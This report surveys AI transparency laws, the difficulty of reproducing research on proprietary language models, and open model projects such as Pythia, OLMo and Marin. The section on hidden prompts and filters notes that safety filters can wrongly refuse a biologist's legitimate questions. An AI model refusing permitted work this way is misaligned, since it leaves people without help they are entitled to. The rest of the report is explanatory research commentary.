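| AI Act, all general-purpose models | providers on the EU market | training summary | technical documentation, unless exempt | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, systemic risk | models presumed or designated to pose it | nothing further from the provider | test results, incidents | the same |
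| SB 53 | developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | basic facts; large developers add a risk framework and assessments | incidents, risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
| AB 2013 | developers of generative AI offered in California | training data summary | nothing | none in the law itself |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | large frontier developers | risk framework and model reports | incidents | $1 million, then $3 million |

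### What developers have published

The best evidence of compliance concerns the EU's training-data summaries, which are public. Blankvoort and Pandit, of the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of Mozilla, wrote 242 tests of a summary's quality. The tests measure transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find the summary and understand it well enough to act on it). An exhaustive search found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, from Tech Policy Press, reported in March that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published any.

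The threat of fines seems to have led more companies to publish summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) appeared five days after enforcement began. By early December, the lab's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had found 80 summaries. MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary in August, but ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent had published theirs by December. Part of the increase reflects new models and further searching, but OpenAI, Google and xAI all began publishing summaries once the AI Office could fine them.

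The quality improved much less. Of the 64 summaries the lab had graded by December, 46 received a C or C+ for transparency, and 27 received a D+ or lower for usefulness. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | open | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | open | B+ | B+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | open | B | C+ |
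| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | closed | C | D+ |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | open | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | open | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | open | D | F |

Most of the high grades went to small European developers, several of which also publish their training data. They have much less money than OpenAI or Meta, so cost is a poor excuse for a vague summary. Open weights alone did not lead to good grades, as the results for DeepSeek and Microsoft show.

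The lab's August findings explain why the grades for usefulness were so low. Some companies put their summaries on pages that the researchers found only by accident. The template has a question about which websites the developer's crawlers visited, but no provider had named specific sites. Most said that they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so nobody could check whether a particular page was in it. Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a certain date, and Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a method to filter out illegal content, which is too vague for a website owner to tell what either company did.

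The template is partly at fault. Open Future had proposed that developers give precise figures for the size and composition of their datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the AI Office for settling for broad ranges. One range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which would cover both BLOOM's 366 billion and Writer's 4 trillion.

The lab also listed 46 models that it thought needed a summary but could not find one for. They include Claude Opus 4.6, despite its long system card, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The list also includes IBM's Granite 4.2 and Writer's Palmyra X6, although IBM and Writer had the two highest scores in the 2025 transparency index. A company can do well on a researcher's questionnaire and still miss a legal requirement, or publish the required document where it is hard to find.

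The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and at least one entry is doubtful. Palmyra X5 was already Writer's flagship in May 2025, so its summary is probably not due until August 2027. The tracker has no entry for Moonshot's Kimi or Alibaba's Qwen, so the list may also be incomplete. The grades are the lab's own judgement of quality. A low grade does not prove that a company broke the law, which only the Commission and the courts can decide.

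There is less evidence on California's laws. Orr calls the first disclosures under AB 2013 broad and vague at best. OpenAI's, for instance, lists publicly available internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Copyright owners cannot learn from it whether OpenAI used their work. Since developers also fear copyright suits, a law that requires only a "high-level" summary is unlikely to produce precise disclosures.

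### Whether regulators can stand in for the public

These results could support a case for relying on regulators instead. Companies write vague public documents because competitors and claimants' lawyers read them. They have less reason to be vague with the AI Office, which must protect trade secrets, can test the model itself and can fine a company for an incomplete answer. Google's objections about competitors and data poisoning are also much weaker when only a regulator sees the information.

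Partnership on AI disagrees, arguing in its 2026 report that private disclosure alone cannot create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible. The group found that the public now knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. Developers report sexual abuse images of children that people upload or generate, for example, but the frequency of other kinds of misuse remains unknown. The EU and California now require some developers to report serious incidents, but only to regulators, so these laws alone will not give the public this information.

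The case for publication is clearest for training data. The EU's summary of this data is meant to help people enforce their rights, including copyright. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found nothing in Anthropic's summaries about which sites it had scraped. Confidential disclosure to EU regulators would not help the owner of a smaller website that had been scraped, because the owner would not know there was anything to complain about.

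Regulators also miss problems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of the Commission's enforcement. The AI Accountability Lab found missing and evasive summaries and passed its findings to the AI Office, which it could do only because the summaries were supposed to be public. Outsiders cannot do the same for the technical documentation. EU authorities must also delete information they have collected once they no longer need it, so future researchers may never see it.

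Some critics think both kinds of disclosure leave out the most important information. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that safety depends on decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that no law makes developers disclose these as decisions. Orr similarly complains that a list of training data sources does not explain why a developer chose them. The technical documentation for EU regulators must give reasons for key design choices, so regulators may learn some of this, but the public will not.

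Private reporting is better for details that would help an attacker, such as a still-working way to bypass a model's safeguards. Publication is still needed when outsiders, such as copyright owners and researchers, have to act on the information themselves. Incident reports fall in between, because the details may be sensitive but the totals usually are not. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that aggregates the incidents developers have reported to it, without naming the companies.

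## Reproducing research done on proprietary models

Documentation describes a model, but researchers usually have to run the model again to check a published result. This can be difficult or impossible if the company that owns the model updates it and eventually withdraws it. Much research now depends on such models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) examined 74,029 papers from the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, and found that 47.8% of those published since 2023 used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

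### What researchers need to repeat a study

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) calls a result reproducible if another group can obtain it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if another group can obtain it with its own. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) point out that studies of commercial models fit neither definition well, because the model may have changed since the original study. A group's needs also depend on which part of the work it wants to repeat.

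| Task | What it needs | Proprietary model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun an evaluation | the same version, questions, prompts, settings and scoring code | possible while the provider still offers that version | possible with enough hardware |
| Repeat an experiment that alters or inspects the model | the weights, and sometimes the training data or checkpoints | only as far as the API allows | usually possible |
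| Retrain the model from scratch | the data, code, settings and compute | impossible for outsiders | impossible unless the developer also releases the data and code |

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) concludes that researchers cannot study the mechanisms inside a closed model. The lack of access also limits simpler work, such as estimating how confident a model is in its answer, which a doctor who asks for a diagnosis would want to know. Most ways of estimating this use the probabilities the model gave to its possible answers, and users of a fully closed product cannot see them. They can ask the model to state its confidence, but the number it gives may not match the probabilities it computed.

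Some APIs let researchers fine-tune a model, but the provider can end the service. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. After that, anyone who wants to repeat an earlier fine-tuning experiment on an OpenAI model will have to use a different model, unless the company makes an exception.

Hardly anyone retrains a large model to check a result, because it costs too much. Smaller models are affordable to retrain, but the attempt often fails. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested AI agents on reproducing 100 machine-learning papers, sorted into three tiers called Run, Retrain and Reimplement. An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded with 41% of the Run papers, 27% of Retrain and 12% of Reimplement. Two weaker agents also did worst on Reimplement, but did slightly better on Retrain than on Run.

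### Withdrawn models

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end support for Codex, a model for writing code, three days later. In the AI Snake Oil article *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reported finding 96 preprints with Codex in their abstracts. If a researcher repeated an experiment from one of these papers on a newer model and got a different result, nobody could tell whether the cause was the new model or a mistake in the original paper.

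OpenAI responded to the criticism by offering continued access to Codex, for a limited period, to researchers whose applications it approved. It had a partial excuse for the short notice, since Codex had been in a free trial phase for more than a year, as Willison (2023) mentions in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*.

OpenAI now gives much more warning before it retires a model. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, although it may retire a preview model with about two weeks' notice. Dated versions also last longer than in 2023, when OpenAI kept each one for only three months. The version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 will have lasted 16 months when it shuts down on 11 December 2026, and a GPT-4o version from August 2024 will have lasted 29 months when it shuts down in January 2027. Some customers may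 be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity.

This is an improvement, but other scientists may want to check a result years after its publication. OpenAI will shut down o3, the model used to score the company in the 2025 transparency index, on the same day as GPT-5. Governments can interrupt access too. Dong and colleagues cite the US government's suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026.

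### Changes between versions

A model can also change while keeping its name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, using the same questions for each version and a setting that kept randomness low. In one task, the models had to reason step by step about whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. In another, they had to count the "happy" numbers in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1.

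| Accuracy | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |

GPT-4's average answer to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters to four. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason and answered only yes or no, nearly always "no".

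Many people concluded from a study by Chen and colleagues that GPT-4 had got worse. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, arguing that Chen and colleagues had confused ability with behaviour. A model acquires its abilities mainly in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat, while regular fine-tuning changes how it responds to a particular prompt. In the first version of the study, every number in the prime test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that neither version of GPT-4 was actually testing them, since the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They also objected to the coding task, in which Chen and colleagues had checked whether the output ran as it stood, so that a correct program with a sentence of explanation around it counted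 as a failure.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84%. This is compatible with the result from Narayanan and Kapoor, who had excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which are easy to recognise because they end in an even digit or a 5. The March version could probably spot these easy composites, whereas the June version called almost everything composite. Accuracy on this test did fall, but that is poor evidence that GPT-4 had lost a mathematical ability.

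Whichever side was right about the cause, a researcher who repeated a March experiment on the June version could have got a very different result. However, the study compared versions with different dates, so it does not show that a single dated version changes. OpenAI promises that dated versions stay stable, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has yet established how well it keeps this promise.

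### Hidden prompts, filters and terms of use

When researchers test a commercial product, they are testing its filters, tools and hidden system prompt (the company's standing instructions) as well as the underlying model. If a chatbot does well at arithmetic, for example, a built-in calculator may be doing the calculations. Michaelov and colleagues consider this a serious problem for comparisons between companies, since small changes in a prompt can greatly affect a model's answers and most companies keep their system prompts secret. Anthropic is one of the few that publish any part of theirs.

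An API removes some of these additions, but users still cannot see everything that happens between their request and the answer. According to Dong and colleagues, a cloud service or an intermediary may also offer a different version of a model from the developer's own API, or even a different model under the same name. No major conference or journal in their field asks authors to record which service they used to access a model.

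Filters can prevent research in entire areas. Anthropic and OpenAI block some requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to prevent misuse. The small models that do the filtering make mistakes, so a biologist with a legitimate question may get no answer. A company can also tighten a filter after a study is published, so an attempt to reproduce it could fail even though the underlying model is the same.

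Terms of use also impose legal limits. They commonly forbid using a model's outputs to train a competing model and trying to bypass a model's safeguards, which some safety researchers need to do. Some researchers have therefore called for legal protection for good-faith testing.

### Test questions in the training data

A test is supposed to measure how well a model handles new questions. If some of the questions were in its training data, the model may have memorised the answers. Suppose that a model saw a share *c* of the questions during training, and that its accuracy is *a* on those and *b* on the rest. Its score is then

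score = c × a + (1 − c) × b.

If a model has already seen a fifth of a test's questions, and answers 95% of those and 60% of the rest correctly, it scores 67%. Readers who do not know what share of the questions it had seen cannot tell it from a model that would score 67% on entirely new questions.

Unlike the other problems, train-test overlap does not stop anyone from repeating the result. Another group would get the same 67% and might wrongly take this as confirmation.

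Developers can look for overlap by searching their training data for passages from the test, although a simple search misses paraphrases and translations. Outsiders without the data have to use indirect methods, such as writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether the score drops, but a drop could also mean that the new questions are harder. The simplest remedy would be for developers to publish the results of their own searches, but according to Wan and colleagues, none of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index adequately did so. A secret test like those Amazon used for Ergo makes overlap less likely, but outsiders cannot rerun it.

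### Private testing on a leaderboard

Published scores can also mislead if a company chooses which of its results the public sees. Chatbot Arena, an influential ranking of language models, shows users two answers from anonymous models and asks which is better. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the probability that the first one wins is

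P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time, and one with a lead of 11 points 51.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model, then released one and left the other scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 variants in one month before releasing Llama 4.

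This practice can raise a company's score through luck alone. If 27 variants are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors too high, or about 20 points if the margin of error is ±20 points.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed much of the study. It calculated that a model's score would be only about 11 points higher after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that this boost would shrink as people voted on the released model. A larger figure of over 100 points came from a simulation in which, LMArena argued, Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. LMArena also said that its policy, published in March 2024, let any company test as many variants as LMArena's system had room for. It considers it good if this helps companies find their best model.

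LMArena makes a good case about the size of the boost, but its answer to the complaint about unpublished scores is weaker. Willison thought this complaint was the most interesting point in the paper and was disappointed that LMArena's first replies skipped it. People could also use the unpublished scores to judge how reliably a company builds good models. LMArena releases its ranking code and some of its voting data so that anyone can audit the leaderboard, but an auditor also needs the scores of the variants that companies never released.

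Singh and colleagues also complained about who received the data. Companies learn from the prompts and votes in their models' contests, and OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the total. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models' share and put it at 40.9%. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Singh and colleagues gave 8.9% for fully open models and another 29.7% for open-weight ones, or 38.6% together.

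Arena data may be valuable for training. When Singh and colleagues increased its share of a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.

Many of the study's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had entered its own models, while LMArena was defending its own product. LMArena promised to mark models that it had retired, after Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had silently removed and only 47 that it officially listed as retired. It would also label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in if the model's developer had tested more than ten variants at once. It did not promise to publish every private score, which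 was the study's first recommendation.

Llama 4 also showed how open weights can help with such problems. Meta had customised a version of its Maverick model to please human voters and entered it on the LMArena leaderboard, and people assumed its rank applied to the version they could download. LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and then added the downloadable version to the leaderboard so people could compare the two.

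### How many results outsiders can repeat

Dong and colleagues' survey found 20,575 papers that used a closed model from the three big providers, and 95% of them used one from OpenAI. By June 2026, providers had shut down or planned to shut down at least one model version used in 71.6% of these papers, and at least one was already gone for 34.3%. Many papers tested several models, so only 1,348 (6.6%) used closed models from these providers that were all gone. That number will grow. The number of papers that used a model with an announced or completed shutdown nearly tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026.

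These figures are estimates. Dong and colleagues used a language model to find the model names in each paper, and 94.6% of the 425 names checked manually were correct. Only 14% of mentions gave an exact version. Where a paper named only a family, such as "GPT-4", the researchers generally used that family's retirement date. They did not examine what each paper used the model for, and losing a model matters less if it only helped to label some data.

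Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat published work. They started with 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of those seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five were complete enough to run. They ran each of the five up to 30 times, or until they had spent about $500. They could not fully reproduce any of the five, though most of the results they checked in two of them held up.

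In the worst case, the original paper reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages, while the repeat runs gave between 45.6% and 55.3%. The paper did not specify the version of GPT-4, so a difference in version may explain the gap. By contrast, in a study of software that reads computer logs, 25 of 32 results fell within the range of the repeat runs.

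Closed models don't explain all these failures. The table shows the most common problems among the 18 papers, some of which had more than one.

| Problem | Papers |
|---|---|
| Missing scripts or other materials | 6 |
| Conflicting or unspecified software versions | 6 |
| Errors in the code | 5 |
| Withdrawn model | 5 |
| Incomplete instructions | 4 |

Model withdrawal is the only one of these obstacles to reproduction that is specific to commercial AI. Of the 85 papers, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to be useful, so open weights alone would not have made those 50 reproducible. Even among the 16 papers with an ACM badge certifying that others could reuse their materials, half did not meet the badge's requirements a year later.

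Authors could prevent many of these failures by preparing their materials better. *ReproBridge* (2026) had an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, try to reproduce 1,029 results from published machine-learning papers. The agent reproduced 72–74% of them using the code as released, and 92–94% using better-prepared versions of the same materials. Those rates are much higher than Angermeir and colleagues', but the two studies chose their papers differently, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

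### What open weights solve

Open weights let researchers rerun a study on the same version of a model, since a saved copy of the file never changes, and avoid hidden system prompts and filters. Michaelov and colleagues consider open weights sufficient for evaluating and comparing models. Researchers still have to say which file they used, and Dong and colleagues found that 19% of the mentions of open-weight models did not even give the size. Saving a copy is also sensible, because a developer can replace or delete the original.

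The same weights can nevertheless give different answers to the same question. Chatbots normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so its answers should be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers gave an open-weight Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

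The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A model's answer can depend on how busy the server is. A server usually processes several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and the answers diverge from there.

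Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant software so that batch size no longer affected the order of calculations, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This slowed the model down. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. The method also does not guarantee the same answer on a different chip or software version. It can also help with training. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate training runs of an 8-billion-parameter model produced identical curves. People who use a proprietary API cannot make this change themselves, and Michaelov and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer fully repeatable output.

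Most studies do not need identical wording as long as the average result is stable, and that stability depends on what they measure. In 30 repetitions of a study of GPT-3.5's ability to find security flaws, Angermeir and colleagues found that accuracy in one set-up stayed between 50% and 54%. Precision, the share of reported flaws that were real, ranged from 50% to 82%. A single run could have given either precision figure, so repeating an experiment several times is worthwhile with any model.

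Open weights do not help much with detecting train-test overlap or studying how particular data shaped a model's behaviour, since doing either properly requires the training data. A few projects release their data and checkpoints for this reason.

Cost is another limit. The median open-weight model in Dong and colleagues' survey had 8 billion parameters, and results from such small models may not apply to the most capable ones. A researcher who cannot afford to run a large open-weight model can use it through a hosting company's API, but the company may quantize or update it. This creates some of the same problems as using a closed model, although other people can still check the result on their own copy.

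### When a dated version is enough

Many studies do not need a model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that a model can do something at least once, or to produce solutions that people can check without the model. For instance, a mathematical proof written by a proprietary model remains valid after the company withdraws the model.

For ordinary evaluations, a dated API version with published prompts, settings and code gives other researchers a fair chance of repeating the work while that version is available. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reprints a conference checklist that lists access to a hosted model as one way to make a result reproducible and requires only that other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". This standard is reasonable at publication, but it does not cover what happens once the model is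 shut down. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between specifying the exact version and better reproducibility, but they had only five runnable studies, which is far too few to settle the question.

Dong and colleagues propose that authors plan for a model's retirement by recording how they accessed it and when its provider intends to withdraw it. Authors would also publish the model's raw answers, repeat the test on a named open-weight model, or state that exact repetition will become impossible. Publishing the answers usually takes little effort, and it lets other people check the scoring and statistics indefinitely. Some studies publish less. *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* released only the lengths and digital fingerprints of the answers by default. The fingerprints can show whether someone has altered a file, but not whether the answers were scored correctly.

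In the dispute over GPT-4, Chen and colleagues had released all their prompts and the models' responses. From these, Narayanan and Kapoor could see that GPT-4 was listing possible divisors without testing them, but Narayanan and Kapoor needed access to the models to try composite numbers. OpenAI has since withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5 used in that study, so anyone with a new question about them can only consult the published responses.

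## Fully open models and the community that builds them

Researchers who want to study how a model learned need its training data and checkpoints, and few developers publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Most models released with their training data and checkpoints come from a few non-profits, universities and volunteer groups, and from the company Hugging Face.

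### Who builds models in the open

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on Discord who wanted an open counterpart to GPT-3. They compiled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, and used donated computers to train several models, including GPT-J. The group became a non-profit institute in 2023 and that spring released Pythia, a family of small models for research.

BigScience, which built BLOOM, was a temporary project with a more formal structure. Hugging Face and French researchers obtained roughly €3 million worth of time on a public supercomputer and invited others to join. About 30 working groups divided the work, from collecting data to testing the model. The founders planned for the project to last one year, and the collaboration trained no larger successor.

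The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) employs its researchers and has released new versions of OLMo since early 2024. It publishes every dataset, checkpoint and other input between the raw text and the finished model, which it calls the "model flow". In its technical report on OLMo 3, Ai2 estimates that the 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million, excluding salaries, based on 1,024 chips running for 56 days at $2 an hour each. Ai2 later extended the model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 chips, which raised its score on a mathematics test by more than five points.

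Marin, which David Hall and Percy Liang started at Stanford in 2024, publishes its work as it happens. Anyone can propose or run an experiment, and the project shares its mistakes as well as its results. Before a large run, the team publicly predicts the final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and then streams the measurements live. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one person kept the 32B run going on most days. The project now has ten full-time staff, employed by the non-profit Open Athena.

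Marin was open to everyone, but outsiders did not contribute much at first. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes Snowball, released in October 2026, as the first Marin model with substantial contributions from researchers outside Stanford and Open Athena. These contributors included people at Berkeley and a German supercomputing centre, who improved the model's use of a computer terminal and taught it to correct its own mistakes.

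Apertus is a Swiss public project led by researchers at the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich. Its models are trained at CSCS, the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes training data in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. The project released version 1.5 in July 2026, adding images and experimental speech input. CSCS (2026) reports that the canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without relying on a commercial provider.

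The table lists the main releases. The numbers of tokens are for pre-training.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost or hardware | Published besides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | about €3 million | code, checkpoints, much of the data |
| Pythia (EleutherAI, 2023) | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | donated compute | data in its exact order, code, 154 checkpoints per model |
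| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face, 2025) | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 384 chips for 24 days | data mixture, settings, checkpoints |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | 7 and 32 billion | about 6 trillion | $2.75 million for the larger | data, code, checkpoints, logs |
| Apertus (2025) | 8 and 70 billion | 15 trillion | up to 4,096 chips | code, checkpoints, scripts to rebuild the data |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | 8 and 70 billion | 4 and 2 trillion more | public supercomputer | data, code, checkpoints, logs |
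| Marin 535B (2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 18 trillion | 768 chips for under three months | data recipe, code, checkpoints, live logs |
| Olmicro (Ai2, 2026) | 275 million to 2.7 billion | 0.4 to 5 trillion | a week on 128 chips for the largest | data, code, 1,707 checkpoints |

Marin 535B finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). It still needs post-training before it is much use as an assistant. Ai2 published *Introducing Olmicro* on 30 November. Chip companies also release fully open models. AMD, which gains if people learn to train models on its hardware, trained a 16-billion-parameter model on its own chips. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), it promises to release checkpoints from every major stage of training.

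Small models can be very cheap to train. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes training a model with 2 billion parameters for less than $5,090. *Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes how a university group trained models that rank search results, mostly using a handful of chips.

### What Pythia's checkpoints revealed

Stella Biderman and colleagues built the models described in *Pythia* (2023) for studying how a model changes during training and how its size affects it. There are eight sizes. EleutherAI trained each one twice, once on the Pile and once on a version with duplicate documents removed. Within each set, every model saw the same text in the same order, in 143,000 steps of 1,024 passages with 2,048 tokens each:

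143,000 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 300 billion tokens.

EleutherAI also published software that reconstructs which passages a model saw at each training step. Researchers can compare a model shortly before and after it saw a particular passage, or compare models that are nearly identical except for size, neither of which is possible with only the final weights.

Models can recite parts of their training data, including private details and copyrighted text. In an early study, Biderman and colleagues tested whether a passage's position in the training data affects how likely a model is to memorise it. They gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages and counted a passage as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Memorised passages were spread roughly evenly throughout training, so a developer can't expect to protect sensitive text by moving it to the beginning or the end.

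In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, also from 2023, Biderman and other colleagues tested whether a small model could predict what a large one would memorise. They measured

precision = passages both models memorised ÷ passages the small model memorised,

recall = passages both models memorised ÷ passages the large model memorised.

The 12-billion-parameter model had memorised 95.6% of the passages that the 70-million-parameter model had, but these shared passages were only 19.7% of everything the larger model had memorised. Even the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorised only 79.5% of the largest model's passages. A developer who tests a small model first will therefore get reliable warnings about some passages but miss many others.

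Checkpoints also let researchers experiment on training itself. Biderman and colleagues restarted the training of Pythia models from a point near the end, after replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining text. The retrained models showed less gender stereotyping on standard tests. Since the original models had seen the same text with the original pronouns, this is good evidence that the pronouns caused the difference. Comparing finished models from two different companies could not isolate this cause, because the models would differ in many other ways.

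Researchers have since used OLMo's checkpoints in similar ways. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) used the internal activity of OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model to predict activity in human brains, at ten checkpoints from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens into training. A difference in prediction accuracy between the left and right hemispheres emerged as the model learned the formal rules of language. The study needed the earlier checkpoints to find when this difference appeared, since the final weights could have shown only that it existed.

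Few models are suitable for such work. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of the order in which models acquire skills, used OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Pythia and two models from the LLM360 project. It excluded the smallest Pythia models because they performed too poorly. Even the largest Pythia model does no better than guessing on MMLU, a common test of general knowledge, so Ai2 built Olmicro as a modern replacement. Pre-training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on eight chips, so a university group could repeat the whole run with one change.

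### Tracing an answer to its training text

Published training data also lets people look for the source of a model's answer. Ai2 released a tool for this, OLMoTrace, in April 2025. It searches an index of the trillions of tokens in OLMo's training data, which is sorted so that finding an exact phrase takes seconds.

OLMoTrace first finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Many are common phrases that reveal nothing, so the program estimates how unusual each stretch is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens,

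f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × f(tₙ),

and keeps those with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and puts the ones most relevant to the conversation first. If OLMo gives a wrong date, for example, a user may discover that a page in the training data had the same wrong date.

A match does not prove that the document caused the answer, because the model might have given the same answer without that document. The only direct way to find out is to retrain the model without it. The search also misses text that the model has paraphrased. Still, outsiders cannot do even this limited search with R1 or Qwen.

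Ai2 says its open releases have helped independent researchers find unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge and the origins of some of a model's reasoning. Ai2 is promoting its own work, but this kind of research requires more than a model's weights.

### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 described the training method in some detail but came without the training data, the code or many of the settings. DeepSeek first trained its V3 base model with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as mathematics problems. This alone produced R1-Zero. For R1, DeepSeek began with a small set of worked examples and added further rounds of training, including one on about 800,000 samples. It also used those samples to fine-tune smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, a form of distillation.

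Within days, Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to fill in the missing parts. It aimed to recreate the small distilled models, recreate the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and take a base model through the entire process.

Open-R1 reached the first goal in May 2025. The team could not get DeepSeek's 800,000 samples, so it used R1 to solve many problems, which was possible because R1's weights were public. It kept about 350,000 solutions that passed checks, covering mathematics, programming and science, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on them. The table compares the scores that Hugging Face published for this model and DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size.

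| Test | DeepSeek's 7B model | Open-R1's 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4 | 39.4 |

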